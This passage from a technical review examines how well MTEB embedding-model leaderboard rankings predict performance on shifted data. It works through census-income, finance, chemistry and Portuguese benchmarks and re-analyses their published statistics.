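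A rough calculation shows why typical variation would not produce the extreme result. Suppose two equally good models score about 70, and their scores are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The best of 40 prompts is then about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean and the worst about as far below it, so giving one model its best prompt and the other its worst separates them by about 12 points on every dataset, always in the same direction. If prompts are chosen at random, the difference on one dataset has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Averaged over eleven datasets, this falls to about 1.2 points, provided that the effects of prompt choice are independent across datasets. Random prompt choice could therefore reverse the order of two models one point apart, but is very unlikely to reverse two that are five points apart.

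Most of the six models had reported scores above the median for their prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to selective reporting of favourable results in science, but note that it need not be deliberate. A more innocent explanation is that a developer may have trained the model with its default prompt, in which case a user who follows the documentation would get the same benefit.

Users can't easily tell a good prompt by reading it. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tried about 50 instructions on eight models, including some written for unrelated tasks and one made of random keystrokes. On a set of science questions, they took the top-scoring instructions, as many as there were relevant ones, and found that between 43% and 86% of these were not relevant to retrieval. For Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the best models on that test, the random keystrokes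 were among them. Relevant instructions scored higher on average for seven of the eight models, but relevance explained at most 27% of the variation in scores, and about 10% or less for all models but one. Much of a prompt's effect therefore behaves like noise in the ranking.

### Which differences in rank are real

A Borda score divided by the number of datasets differs between two models by exactly the difference in their average ranks, so a standard test for average ranks applies. For k models and N datasets, the Nemenyi test calls two models different if their average ranks differ by more than

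q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N)),

where q is 3.16 for ten models at the 5% level. With ten datasets the threshold is 4.3 places, and with the 131 on the multilingual board it is 1.2. *GraphNetz* (2026), which uses a test of this kind for another family of models, notes that ten tasks are rarely enough to confirm a small gap. The real threshold on the multilingual board is probably higher than 1.2, because many of its datasets resemble one another and so provide less evidence than 131 independent ones.

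The test can also be too strict, because it ignores how consistently one model beats another. In Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's results with default prompts, KaLM leads multilingual-e5-large-instruct by 1.7 places on average, less than the 2.3 the test requires for six models and eleven datasets. But when the researchers resampled the datasets, the 90% interval for KaLM's rank ran from first to second, and the e5 model stayed third. A better method is to resample the difference between two models directly. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends this and notes that two models may differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap.

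A lead of one place is therefore weak evidence unless the scores are far apart. A gap between groups of models is stronger evidence. With default prompts, the same resampling could not separate KaLM from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, but these two leaders stayed ahead of the other four models. The intervals of the three BGE models overlapped at the bottom of the ranking.

It is less clear whether the top of the leaderboard is more stable than the middle. In French clustering, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Qwen3-Embedding-8B kept their high places under nearly all designs, while mid-ranked models built on Mistral-7B moved more. But in English clustering, most of one group of mid-ranked models hardly moved. A first-place model can also only move down, which by itself makes top ranks look steadier. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues' plots include only models that reached the top ten under at least one scheme,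 so they can't be used to judge stability at the bottom of the leaderboard.

The gap between neighbouring scores matters more than a model's rank. *FLARE* (2026) compared its own ranking of eight embedding models with one from labelled tasks, leaving out one model at a time. The rank correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.61 on a dataset where the models' scores were close together, and from 0.86 to 0.96 on one where they were far apart.

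Reliability changes with the choice of models for the same reason. If true scores across a whole board have a standard deviation of 5 points and the error has a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is 25/26, or 0.96. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same error reduces reliability to 0.5. If a study tested only those leaders, and its shifted test was no more reliable than that, the expected correlation between the original and shifted scores would be about 0.5 even if the shift had changed nothing.

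## Census records written as sentences: the most direct test

A direct test of whether leaderboard rank predicts robustness requires encoders with known ranks and a task with scores from before and after a real shift. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on United States census records in *Data Curation Matters*, a poster at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They concluded that MTEB rank is not correlated with out-of-distribution generalization, but their published scores support a much narrower conclusion about rank. Their other finding, about classifiers that give everyone the same answer, has better support.

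### From a census row to a prediction

The data come from ACS Income, a dataset drawn from the American Community Survey. Each row holds nine facts about a working adult, such as age, schooling, occupation and weekly hours. The label is whether the person earned more than $50,000 in 2018. The test runs as follows:

1. A program writes each row as text with a simple template ("The [feature name] is [value]") and adds an instruction that describes the task.
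2. A fixed encoder turns the text into 4,096 numbers.
3. A classifier learns from the embeddings and labels of people in California.
4. The same encoder embeds records from Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas and Puerto Rico, and the classifier predicts their labels.

The score on other Californian records is the ordinary score, and the scores on records from the five other places are the shifted scores. MTEB's own classification tasks stop before step 4.

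The shift is largely a Y|X shift, because the table leaves out much of what determines pay, such as local wage levels. Suppose that 70% of the people who fit a certain description earn more than the threshold in California, but only 20% do in Puerto Rico. A classifier trained only on Californian records predicts "above" for everyone who fits the description, so it is right about 70% of them in California and 20% in Puerto Rico. The template includes the name of the state, but the classifier cannot learn what another name implies from Californian records alone.

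### What one encoder had shown

The procedure comes from Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They tested whether embedding census records helps under such shifts, compared with feeding the raw table to a classifier. They used three prediction tasks (income, recent change of address, and public health insurance), each with 2,550 pairs of training and test states. When they split the losses by cause, differences in the labels of similar people accounted for most of them, and differences in the people themselves accounted for the rest.

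The only encoder tested was E5-Mistral. A pair counted as decisive if the best method led the second by more than one point. A small neural network trained on E5-Mistral's embeddings beat every method that used the raw table in 85% of the decisive pairs for income, 78% for change of address and 45% for health insurance. Training the network further on 32 labelled records from the new state raised these shares to 86%, 86% and 56%. In the 500 health-insurance pairs with the strongest Y|X shifts, it raised the average score by 5.4 points.

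Even for the results without this further training, Zeng and colleagues used 32 other labelled records from the new state to choose the classifier's settings. They suggest that an encoder adds knowledge about the world that the table lacks, which makes the classifier easier to adapt. They left the comparison of different encoders to later work, and Mattioli and colleagues set out to make it.

### Four encoders in five new places

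Mattioli and colleagues took four encoders from the MTEB leaderboard of 1 March 2025: Linq-Embed-Mistral (rank 2), SFR-Embedding-Mistral (5), E5-Mistral (9) and Zeta-Alpha-E5-Mistral (177). All four produce embeddings of the same length, so length can't explain differences between them. For the main comparison, they trained one small neural network per encoder, all with the same settings.

They report accuracy and macro F1. The F1 score for a class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of people the classifier correctly puts in the class, FP is the number it wrongly puts there, and FN is the number it misses. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, so the few high earners in Puerto Rico count as much as the many low earners.

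Each cell gives accuracy, then macro F1. The last row shows the scores a program would get by answering "below" for everyone, calculated from the share of low earners in each place.

| Encoder (MTEB rank) | California | Puerto Rico | Alabama | Arizona | Alaska | Arkansas | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq (2) | 78.7 / 77.6 | 66.6 / 55.5 | 76.0 / 74.0 | 72.3 / 71.6 | 74.3 / 73.8 | 71.4 / 68.8 | 72.1 / 68.7 |
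| SFR (5) | 82.4 / 81.0 | 86.5 / 69.8 | 80.7 / 76.2 | 76.7 / 68.4 | 77.2 / 76.2 | 80.2 / 74.3 | 80.2 / 73.0 |
| E5-Mistral (9) | 81.9 / 81.1 | 90.1 / 56.7 | 79.2 / 76.7 | 80.9 / 77.7 | 74.6 / 74.5 | 81.0 / 75.1 | 81.2 / 72.2 |
| Zeta (177) | 82.8 / 81.6 | 88.0 / 69.6 | 80.4 / 75.7 | 77.4 / 69.8 | 76.9 / 76.3 | 80.1 / 68.2 | 80.6 / 71.9 |
| Always "below" | 62.0 / 38.3 | 89.4 / 47.2 | 68.9 / 40.8 | 66.0 / 39.8 | 61.3 / 38.0 | 73.2 / 42.3 | 71.8 / 41.6 |

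Linq never comes first, and it comes last everywhere by accuracy. Its average accuracy in the five new places barely exceeds that of always answering "below". The researchers also write that Zeta was surprisingly superior to the other encoders, but these figures don't support that. Zeta leads in California, where there is no shift. In the five new places it never leads by accuracy, and it leads by macro F1 only in Alaska, by 0.1 points. E5-Mistral leads in three of the five by either measure.

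E5-Mistral had an advantage, though, because Zeng and colleagues had tuned the shared settings on its embeddings, choosing those with the best average macro F1. Other settings might have suited the other encoders better, especially Linq, since it was already three to four points behind in California.

The choice of measure matters a great deal in Puerto Rico. E5-Mistral has the highest accuracy there and is the only encoder to beat the constant answer, but its accuracy and macro F1 together imply that its classifier found only about 100 of the 962 high earners. SFR's classifier found about 550 but also raised some 800 false alarms, so it has lower accuracy and much higher macro F1 than E5-Mistral. High earners are rare in Puerto Rico, so three of the four encoders have higher accuracy there than in California, but all four have lower macro F1.

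### What the scores say about rank

The table can be used to test separately whether the encoders keep their order under shift and whether MTEB rank predicts the drop in performance. The correlations below are calculated from the published scores, and a positive value means that encoders with a better MTEB rank did better.

| Spearman's rho with MTEB rank, four encoders | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
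| Score in California (no shift) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Mean score in the five new places | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Smallness of the drop | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Four models are too few for any of these values to be significant, but the disagreement with MTEB already appears in California, before any shift. The order of the encoders is reversed or nearly reversed there, so whatever makes Linq do badly is present before the data change. The likelier explanations are that sentences made from census tables differ from the texts in MTEB's tasks, or that the classifier's settings were wrong for Linq. Neither would mean that MTEB fails to predict robustness in the narrower sense of keeping performance under shift.

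Whether models higher on the leaderboard lose less depends on the measure. By macro F1, SFR loses 8.0 points on average, Linq 8.9, E5-Mistral 9.0 and Zeta 9.7, which matches the leaderboard order except for one swap. By accuracy, however, Linq loses by far the most, 6.6 points compared with 0.7 for E5-Mistral. The results also depend heavily on Linq. Without it, SFR, E5-Mistral and Zeta rank exactly in leaderboard order by mean macro F1 in the new places.

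The four encoders are also closely related. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a general language model, on a mixture of synthetic and labelled data to produce E5-Mistral. The other three build on E5-Mistral. On the 56 English datasets in the original benchmark of Muennighoff and colleagues, E5-Mistral has a published average of 66.6. Salesforce AI Research's *SFR-Embedding-Mistral* gives 67.6 for SFR, and Linq's developers report 68.2 for their model. The encoders ranked second, fifth and ninth are therefore within 1.6 points of each other. Even a leaderboard that predicted performance under distribution shift well could easily rank three such models in the wrong order.

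The four models' embeddings are not interchangeable, even though the models are closely related. When Mattioli and colleagues trained a classifier on E5-Mistral's embeddings and tested it on those of the other three, it almost never predicted a high income. For the 50,000 Californian test records, it did so 22 times with SFR's embeddings and never with Linq's or Zeta's. A user who swaps one of these encoders for another therefore has to retrain the classifier. The four models still aren't independent tests of MTEB, because they share a base model and much of their training.

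### How often each encoder wins

One neural network trained on one state is a narrow basis for comparison, so Mattioli and colleagues also compared the encoders across all their types of classifier and all combinations of training and test places. Here Zeta did best. They write that it outperformed its competitors in 31% of pairwise comparisons by accuracy and 22% by macro F1. In a series of duels, 31% would be a losing record. The figures are not duels, however, but values of a measure that Zeng and colleagues defined:

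FractionBest = (settings that a method wins by more than Δ) / (settings that any method wins by more than Δ).

A method wins a setting only if it beats all the others. The competitors also included methods that worked on the raw table, such as logistic regression, which won 17% of settings by accuracy, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and won 6%. With at least six methods competing, an even share is at most 17%. Zeta's 31% is well above that, but its 22% by macro F1 is only slightly above. By macro F1, Linq won fewer settings than any other encoder and fewer than the two methods on the raw table. This suggests that its weak results in the main comparison did not come only from unsuitable settings.

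The measure has several drawbacks for judging encoders:

- An encoder that comes a close second everywhere scores zero.
- Similar encoders take wins from one another, so adding or removing a relative can change the order.
- Zeng and colleagues set Δ to one point, which leaves out narrow wins. Mattioli and colleagues set it to zero, so a lead of a hundredth of a point counts in full, and among such similar models many leads are probably small.
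- By accuracy, a useless classifier can win. In Puerto Rico, answering "below" for everyone scores 89.4%, more than SFR, Zeta or Linq reached in the main comparison.

The many settings also come from just six places, one prediction task and the same four encoders.

### Is Zeta's rank real?

The claim that rank and robustness are unrelated relies heavily on Zeta, which ranked 177th but seems to perform about as well as three of the top ten models. Its developers had reported a much higher rank half a year earlier. Câmara (2024) writes in *Fine-tuning an LLM for State-of-the-Art retrieval* that Zeta entered the top ten when they submitted it on 5 September 2024. The leaderboard he shows covers only retrieval tasks.

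Newer models can't explain Zeta's fall from the top ten to 177th, because they would have pushed E5-Mistral down too, and it was still ninth in March. There is also no sign that Zeta was much worse than E5-Mistral at search. Câmara and his colleagues fine-tuned Zeta from E5-Mistral to improve its place on MTEB. On their own reduced versions of 13 retrieval datasets, with 50 queries each, Zeta averaged 68.6 against E5-Mistral's 65.3 and scored higher on 12 of the 13.

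A change of leaderboard is a more likely cause. The older English board, which survives as MTEB's *leaderboard_legacy*, ranked models by their average score. Linq's average of 68.2 could not have put it second there in March 2025, because two other models had already passed 72 by the previous August. Mattioli and colleagues don't name the board they consulted, but it was probably a newer one that used other datasets and ranked models by Borda count. A model earns Borda points only on datasets for which the board has its results. Zeta's documentation, *Zeta-Alpha-E5-Mistral*, lists scores that Zeta Alpha reported itself. If nobody had run Zeta on the newer board's other datasets, it would rank very low there however good it was.

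Two other explanations are possible. The model's files show that Zeta Alpha made a change labelled "fixed weights" some months after the first upload, so someone may have tested a faulty version. Or the rank may be right, if training for search made the model worse at other tasks or in other languages. The public record doesn't settle which explanation is correct, but the board's scores for each dataset on 1 March 2025 would.

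If Zeta belonged first among the four instead of last, rho would change from −0.8 to −0.4 for mean shifted accuracy and from −0.2 to −0.6 for mean shifted macro F1. More importantly, the study would then include only leading models, whose order is the hardest to predict even without a shift.

In the study, an encoder ranked second on MTEB did worse than three related encoders on a classification task with unusual texts, so a high rank does not guarantee good performance on such a task. To show that rank doesn't predict robustness at all, researchers would need to test many more encoders, from different families and all parts of the leaderboard, with settings tuned for each.

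### Classifiers that give everyone the same answer

Mattioli and colleagues also studied the line between ordinary and shifted accuracy. They trained seven types of classifier with a total of 934 settings, first on the raw Californian table and then on each encoder's embeddings. Many of the classifiers trained on embeddings collapsed, predicting the same class for everyone. This happened with all four encoders, although for most types of classifier the same settings had worked on the raw table.

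A collapsed classifier always predicts the same class, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the data. One that always predicts "below" scores 62.0% in California and 89.4% in Puerto Rico, whatever its settings, so all such classifiers lie on a single point in a plot of ordinary against shifted accuracy. In one case, with E5-Mistral's embeddings and a training method that concentrates on the hardest examples, 125 of 203 settings (61.58%) ended up on or right next to that point. Of these, 123 never predicted a high income, and the other two did so for at most eight people in either place.

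R² rose as a result. To see why, suppose that a share p of the classifiers has collapsed, and that among the rest ordinary and shifted accuracy are unrelated, with standard deviations s and t. Let the average of the working classifiers lie a points from the collapse point on the ordinary axis and b points from it on the shifted axis. Then across all classifiers

R² = pa² / (s² + pa²) × pb² / (t² + pb²).

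If p = 0.616 and the working classifiers average 80% in California and 84% in Puerto Rico, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 points, then a is 18, b is 5.4, and R² is 0.65. A straight line seems to account for two thirds of the variation in shifted accuracy, but it doesn't predict which working classifier will do better. It only connects the collapse point to the cluster of working classifiers. In this example it also slopes downwards, because the collapsed classifiers do worse than the working ones in California and better in Puerto Rico.

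Macro F1 stops the collapsed classifiers from looking good, but it doesn't remove the false line. A classifier that never predicts one class has an F1 of zero for that class, so the collapsed classifiers score 38.3 in California and 47.2 in Puerto Rico. They still share a single point, now further from the rest. If the working classifiers average 79 and 65 by macro F1, with standard deviations of 2 and 5, the same formula gives an R² of 0.88. This false line is stronger than before and slopes upwards, as a real one usually would. The remedy is to count how often each classifier predicts each class and remove the collapsed ones before fitting a line. Mattioli and colleagues report that in the Puerto Rico case, the remaining classifiers were far from forming a line by either measure.

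For neural networks trained on California records and tested on Arizona records, accuracy in California predicted accuracy in Arizona when the networks used the raw table, but not when they used embeddings from any of the four encoders. Three methods that adapt a trained classifier to new data did not restore the relation. Each comparison was among classifiers using the same encoder, so even a perfect linear relation would not show that better encoders remain better under shift.

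The collapses are weaker evidence about the embeddings themselves. Seven settings of the neural network collapsed with all four encoders in both California and Puerto Rico, and all seven used the highest learning rate tried. With a lower rate and longer training, the same kind of network reached 79% to 83% in California, so the embeddings did contain the necessary information. Settings that work for a table with nine columns may not work for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, sometimes collapsed more often on the raw table. In one comparison, 26 settings collapsed on the table and only 11 on SFR's embeddings.

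The encoders also rank differently by number of collapses. Of the 96 neural-network settings, 34 collapsed in both California and Puerto Rico with E5-Mistral, 33 with SFR, 31 with Zeta and 12 with Linq. By this measure Linq, which has the best MTEB rank, was the safest choice for a developer who does not tune the classifier, although it did worst in the main comparison.

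## New subjects and new languages: finance, chemistry and Portuguese

The census study compared four closely related encoders on one task. A benchmark for a specialist subject or a single language covers many tasks and can include models from all parts of the leaderboard, so it is a broader test of whether the leaderboard's ranking carries over. It can't properly measure how much each model's performance drops, because its tasks differ from the leaderboard's.

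### Finance

Tang and Yang (2024), in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, built FinMTEB, a collection of 64 finance datasets in English and Chinese that covers seven of MTEB's task types. The texts include annual reports, news, earnings call transcripts and consumer complaints. Tang and Yang tested seven general-purpose encoders on FinMTEB and concluded that MTEB performance does not correlate with performance in finance.

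| Model | MTEB (rank) | FinMTEB (rank) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 (1) | 63.09 (2) | 8.58 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 (2) | 59.98 (4) | 7.18 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 (3) | 64.75 (1) | 1.88 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 (4) | 58.95 (5) | 5.28 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 (5) | 61.36 (3) | 0.90 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 (6) | 54.79 (6) | 4.75 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 (7) | 54.31 (7) | 2.22 |

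These averages appear to be related. Of the 21 pairs of models, 17 keep their order. The squared rank differences sum to 14, which gives a Spearman rank correlation (rho) of 0.75, just below the 0.79 needed for significance with seven models (p = 0.066). The Pearson correlation between the scores, which also takes the size of the gaps into account, is 0.83 (p ≈ 0.02). An approximate 95% interval for rho runs from about 0 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a nearly perfect one, though a fairly strong one fits best.

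Tang and Yang based their conclusion on separate correlations for each task type, none of them significant. The p-values come from the usual approximation, which turns rho into

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and compares it with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For classification, rho is −0.80. With seven models, t would be −2.98 and p would be 0.03, a significant reversal of the order. With five models, t is −2.31 and p is 0.10, which is the published value. The other task types fit five models too:

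| Task type | Rho | Published p | p for five models | p for seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.031 |
| Clustering | −0.70 | 0.18 | 0.188 | 0.080 |
| Summarization | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.285 | 0.154 |
| Retrieval, semantic similarity | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.624 | 0.513 |
| Pair classification | −0.30 | 0.62 | 0.624 | 0.513 |
| Reranking | −0.10 | 0.87 | 0.873 | 0.831 |

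The correlations also suggest that five models were compared rather than seven. For seven models without ties, rho equals 1 − Σd²/56, and Σd² is always even, so the possible values are 0.036 apart. None of them rounds to the published −0.80, 0.30 or 0.60. For five models, the possible values are 0.1 apart, and all the published ones are multiples of 0.1. With five models, a correlation is significant only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed, so a non-significant result was almost inevitable.

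The negative values for classification and clustering are also based on small differences between the models' scores. *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) reports scores by task type for five of the seven models. In finance clustering, four of the five score between 57.3 and 58.0. In classification, all five fall within a 3.6-point range, whereas in retrieval they spread over ten points.

The 2025 paper tests 15 models, including a simple word-count method, on the 35 English datasets. It again reports limited correlation with MTEB, but it repeats the earlier correlations. Its larger table has no MTEB column, so rho can't be calculated from it for the full set. For the five models in both papers, the 2025 finance scores and the 2024 MTEB scores give a rho of 0.90, with only bge-en-icl and e5-mistral swapping ranks. Using the 2024 finance scores for the same models gives 0.80. The two values differ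 because the averages of bge-large and instructor-base rose by about four points between the papers. At least one of the 2024 averages is wrong. A supplementary table lists an average of 57.4 for NV-Embed v2, but its seven task-type scores average 63.2.

Tang and Yang also claim that average scores depend on the benchmark but not on the choice of model. In an analysis of variance on resampled test items, they report an effect size of 1.00 for the benchmark and 0.00 for the model. The zero seems to come from rounding sums of squares to 0.00, since the F statistic they report for the model (1.34, with 6 and 6 degrees of freedom) implies an effect size of 0.57. In the seven models' published averages, differences between models account for 71% of the total variation and the difference between the benchmarks for 21%.

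Higher-ranked models seem to lose more in finance. The rank correlation between a model's MTEB score and its drop from MTEB to FinMTEB is 0.61, though this isn't significant with seven models. Part of the correlation arises because FinMTEB scores are less spread out than MTEB scores (a standard deviation of 3.9 points compared with 5.1). Even if one score were an exact linear function of the other, the top models would have the largest drops. We can infer little from this about which model would lose most if the subject changed but the task stayed the same.

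### Harder text or unfamiliar text?

All seven encoders score lower on FinMTEB, but they would also do so if its datasets were simply harder. Its sentences are longer, 26.4 tokens on average compared with 18.2 in MTEB. Tang and Yang therefore measured the complexity of each dataset in four ways:

- the error rate of GPT-4o mini, a language model, on the dataset's items rewritten as questions;
- the Gunning fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs as 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables);
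- the entropy of the words, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a word's share of the text, which is higher when words are harder to predict;
- the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence.

They sorted the datasets into low, medium and high complexity by each measure. In every group, the encoders' average score was lower on the finance datasets than on the general ones.

The first measure best supports their view that finance is difficult for encoders in its own right. The fitted score is 0.66 − 0.22e for MTEB and 0.61 − 0.46e for FinMTEB, where e is GPT-4o mini's error rate. The fitted FinMTEB score is therefore 5 points lower than the MTEB score when GPT-4o mini makes no errors, and 17 points lower when its error rate is one half.

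The other measures are less convincing. The encoders scored about 0.5 on the finance datasets that are easiest by the fog index and 0.6 on the middling ones, so the index doesn't track difficulty well. For the distance between linked words, the fitted lines predict scores of 0.51 on MTEB and 0.45 on FinMTEB at a distance of 2.67, halfway between the two benchmarks' averages. That is a gap of about 6 points. The lines' intercepts, 1.23 and 0.94, are about 30 points apart, but they apply to a distance of zero, and no sentence has a distance near that. Tang and Yang state that they rescaled complexity to run from 0 to 1, but the coefficients make sense only for unscaled distances. On the rescaled range, the MTEB line would never fall below 0.96, far above the encoders' actual averages.

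Controls of this kind address why the average falls, not whether the order of models changes. If a harder task lowers every model's score by the same number of points, the order stays the same. A very hard task can change the order, because scores bunch together near zero and chance then decides the ranks. Very easy tasks have the same effect near the maximum. In finance reranking, every neural encoder except BERT and FinBERT scores between 96 and 100.

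The library benchmark *SHELF* tests models on two tasks that use the same texts. Each document has two labels, one of 21 subjects and one of 133 genre forms, such as sermons or maps. The average macro F1 was 82.3 for subject and 17.0 for genre form, and every model scored between 60 and 70 points lower on genre form. Yet the rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.815 across 24 models. A harder task can therefore cause a drop many times larger than FinMTEB's without any shift in the texts, while the ranking of models stays mostly the same.

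Small samples can mislead in this comparison. In an early partial run, the first nine models, all with at most 109 million parameters, gave a correlation of only 0.45. If the project had stopped there, it might have reported that rank on the easy task hardly predicts rank on the hard one.

### Chemistry

*ChemTEB* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2024) tested 34 encoders on 35 chemistry datasets, drawn mainly from Wikipedia, safety data sheets and databases of compounds. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large ranked first overall, and Nomic Embedding v1.5, the best open model, ranked second. No model ranked first on every task type.

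Some of the tasks add a new notation to the new subject. They use SMILES strings, which encode a molecule's structure as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). In one task type, the encoder has to match each string to the compound's name, description or formula. Nomic Embedding v1.5 scored 0.0026 out of 1 on this task type. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of such strings in general-purpose models' training data.

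Their ranking method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives these near-zero scores a lot of influence. It adds up 1/(10 + r), where r is a model's rank. The published totals fit a sum over the five task types, although their formula sums over datasets. Under that formula, a model that came last on all 35 datasets would score 35/44, or 0.80, but Nomic's published total is 0.339. Matching chemical strings is one of the five task types, so it determines a fifth of the final score. On that task, the difference between Nomic's 0.0026 and the 0.0010 of MPNet, an older general encoder, can count for as much as the difference between 0.75 and 0.56 in retrieval.

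The two retrieval tasks, by contrast, are hardly shifted, because they are the chemistry-related parts of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two general question collections that MTEB also uses for retrieval. A model that does well on MTEB will probably do well on them, regardless of how well it handles chemistry text. A correlation between the overall ChemTEB ranking and MTEB would combine these tasks with tasks in a notation that the encoders never learned. Correlations for the Wikipedia and safety-sheet tasks alone would be more informative about a change of subject.

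ChemTEB also lets us compare models that have read a lot about a subject with models trained to produce good embeddings. SciBERT, MatSciBERT and Chemical BERT, language models pretrained on scientific or chemical text, score 0.20, 0.11 and 0.17 in retrieval, below the general BERT model's 0.28 and far below Nomic's 0.75. Tang and Yang's 2025 results for finance are similar. FinBERT, pretrained on financial text, averages 42.1, which is better than BERT's 34.2 but well below the 58.9 of instructor-base, a general encoder of the same size.

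Knowledge of the subject helps more when it is added to such training. Tang and Yang trained e5-mistral for a further 100 steps on synthetic financial queries and documents, and its average score rose from 64.75 to 67.67, with the largest gain in classification. But voyage-3-large, a general commercial model, reached 67.65 without being adapted to finance. A user can therefore expect a leaderboard to be reliable for the widest gaps, such as that between a plain language model and a trained encoder, but less reliable for differences of a few points, which some extra training on the subject can reverse.

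### Portuguese

*MTEB-PT* (Stekel, 2026), also called MTEB-BR, is the largest comparison of this kind. It has 22 tasks made from texts written in Brazilian Portuguese, covering subjects including law, medicine and tax. It excludes machine-translated datasets. Of the 93 models it tests, 55 also appeared on MTEB's multilingual leaderboard on 29 June 2026. For these 55, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards was 0.754, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.89. By task type, the correlation ranged from 0.62 for clustering to 0.80 for semantic similarity.

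Little of the disagreement comes from noise in the Portuguese ranking. On average, two of the 22 tasks rank the 93 models with a correlation of 0.53. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k tasks whose mean correlation is r:

reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

With k = 22 and r = 0.53, the ranking's reliability is 0.96. If the multilingual ranking is at least as reliable, the highest correlation we could observe is about 0.96, so most of the gap between the observed correlation of 0.75 and 1 reflects real differences between the two boards.

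A correlation of 0.75 helps a developer choose between two models but is far from decisive. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two models picked at random keep their order about 78% of the time, so around 330 of the 1,485 pairs would be reversed. The order of neighbouring models is much harder to predict. A model in third place on the multilingual board should end up around fifth or sixth in Portuguese, with a 95% chance of being in the top half.

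These figures apply to an average over 22 tasks, but most developers have only one task. If the Portuguese tasks share a single ability, and the multilingual ranking predicts performance only through that ability, the ranking's expected correlation with one Portuguese task is 0.754 × √(0.53/0.96), or about 0.56. At that correlation, the ranking and the task would put two random models in the same order only about 69% of the time.

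Choosing the wrong model near the top may reduce performance only slightly, though. On Stekel's benchmark, the six best models score within 2 points of each other, and the data are insufficient to rank them. EmbeddingGemma-300M, in 13th place, is 3.3 points behind the leader, while scores across all models span 43 points. Stekel considers the multilingual leaderboard a useful first filter, since models outside its top group rarely lead in Portuguese.

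### A model that fell from 3rd to 49th

The two rankings differ most on Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which ranks 3rd of the 55 shared models on the multilingual board and 49th in Portuguese. Ordinary scatter around a correlation of 0.75 would produce a fall this large in fewer than one model in 10,000. The model's squared rank difference (46², or 2,116) is almost a third of the total for all 55 models, and without this model the correlation would be about 0.82.

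The gap is widest in retrieval, where the model scores far below the median, and smaller in classification and clustering. Stekel suggests that the multilingual leaderboard consists mostly of data collected in English and a translated search dataset, so a model can do well there without searching native Portuguese text well. He adds that some divergence is inevitable because he excluded translated data.

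Translation is an unlikely reason for the model's fall of 46 places. Enevoldsen and colleagues removed machine-translated datasets when they designed the multilingual board. Some may remain, but Stekel found a rank correlation of 0.84 between translated and native Portuguese retrieval across 71 models. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues had also found the same model robust in all five languages they tested, although they used MTEB's own datasets.

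E5-Mistral also fell, from 26th to 48th of the 55. Stekel attributes this to its base model, Mistral-7B, which he describes as English-only. But SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which builds on E5-Mistral, ranks tenth of all 93 models. Either Salesforce's additional training greatly improved its results in Portuguese, or something went wrong when E5-Mistral was tested.

A fault in the setup could explain both cases. Encoders built on generative language models are sensitive to details such as the instruction before the text and the side on which short inputs are padded to a common length. Stekel checked the padding side for all of these models and used MTEB's default instructions. However, he cut every input to 512 tokens, and the leaderboard's scores come from separate runs that may have used other settings. In one check, raising the limit for bge-m3 to 2,048 tokens improved its score on long tax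 documents by nearly a quarter. An independent run of the two models on the Portuguese retrieval tasks would show whether their ranks are real.

Researchers have built similar benchmarks for Chinese, Polish, Russian, Persian, Dutch, Vietnamese and other languages, and anyone with their scores could compute the same correlation. For now, most of the evidence on agreement comes from single cases. Stekel notes that multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the best open model in Enevoldsen and colleagues' comparison, ranks only 19th of 93 on his benchmark. Many of the models ahead of it came out after that comparison, so its rank is weaker evidence of reordering than it seems.

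### What changes together with the subject or language

FinMTEB and MTEB-PT change the leaderboard's texts, difficulty, labels and balance of task types all at once. A few comparisons change less, which helps us judge how much each of these matters.

| Source | What changes | What stays the same | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SHELF* | Texts: book passages or catalogue records | Task and set of labels | 24 | 0.96 |
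| *SHELF* | Labels and difficulty | Texts and task type | 24 | 0.82 |
| Stekel | Language, texts, labels, difficulty, task mix | Most task types | 55 | 0.75 |
| Tang and Yang | Subject, texts, labels, difficulty, task mix | Most task types | 7 | 0.75 |
| Stekel | One Portuguese task or another | Language | 93 | 0.53 on average |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because they use different sets of models, and the last row compares single tasks, which are noisier than averages. Still, model rankings changed least when only the texts changed. The scores themselves were less stable. *SHELF* fitted a word-frequency classifier to the book passages and tested it on the catalogue records. The classifier reached a macro F1 of only 21, compared with 56 for one fitted to the records themselves. That test used a single method, so it can't show whether the scores of better encoders would have dropped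 less.

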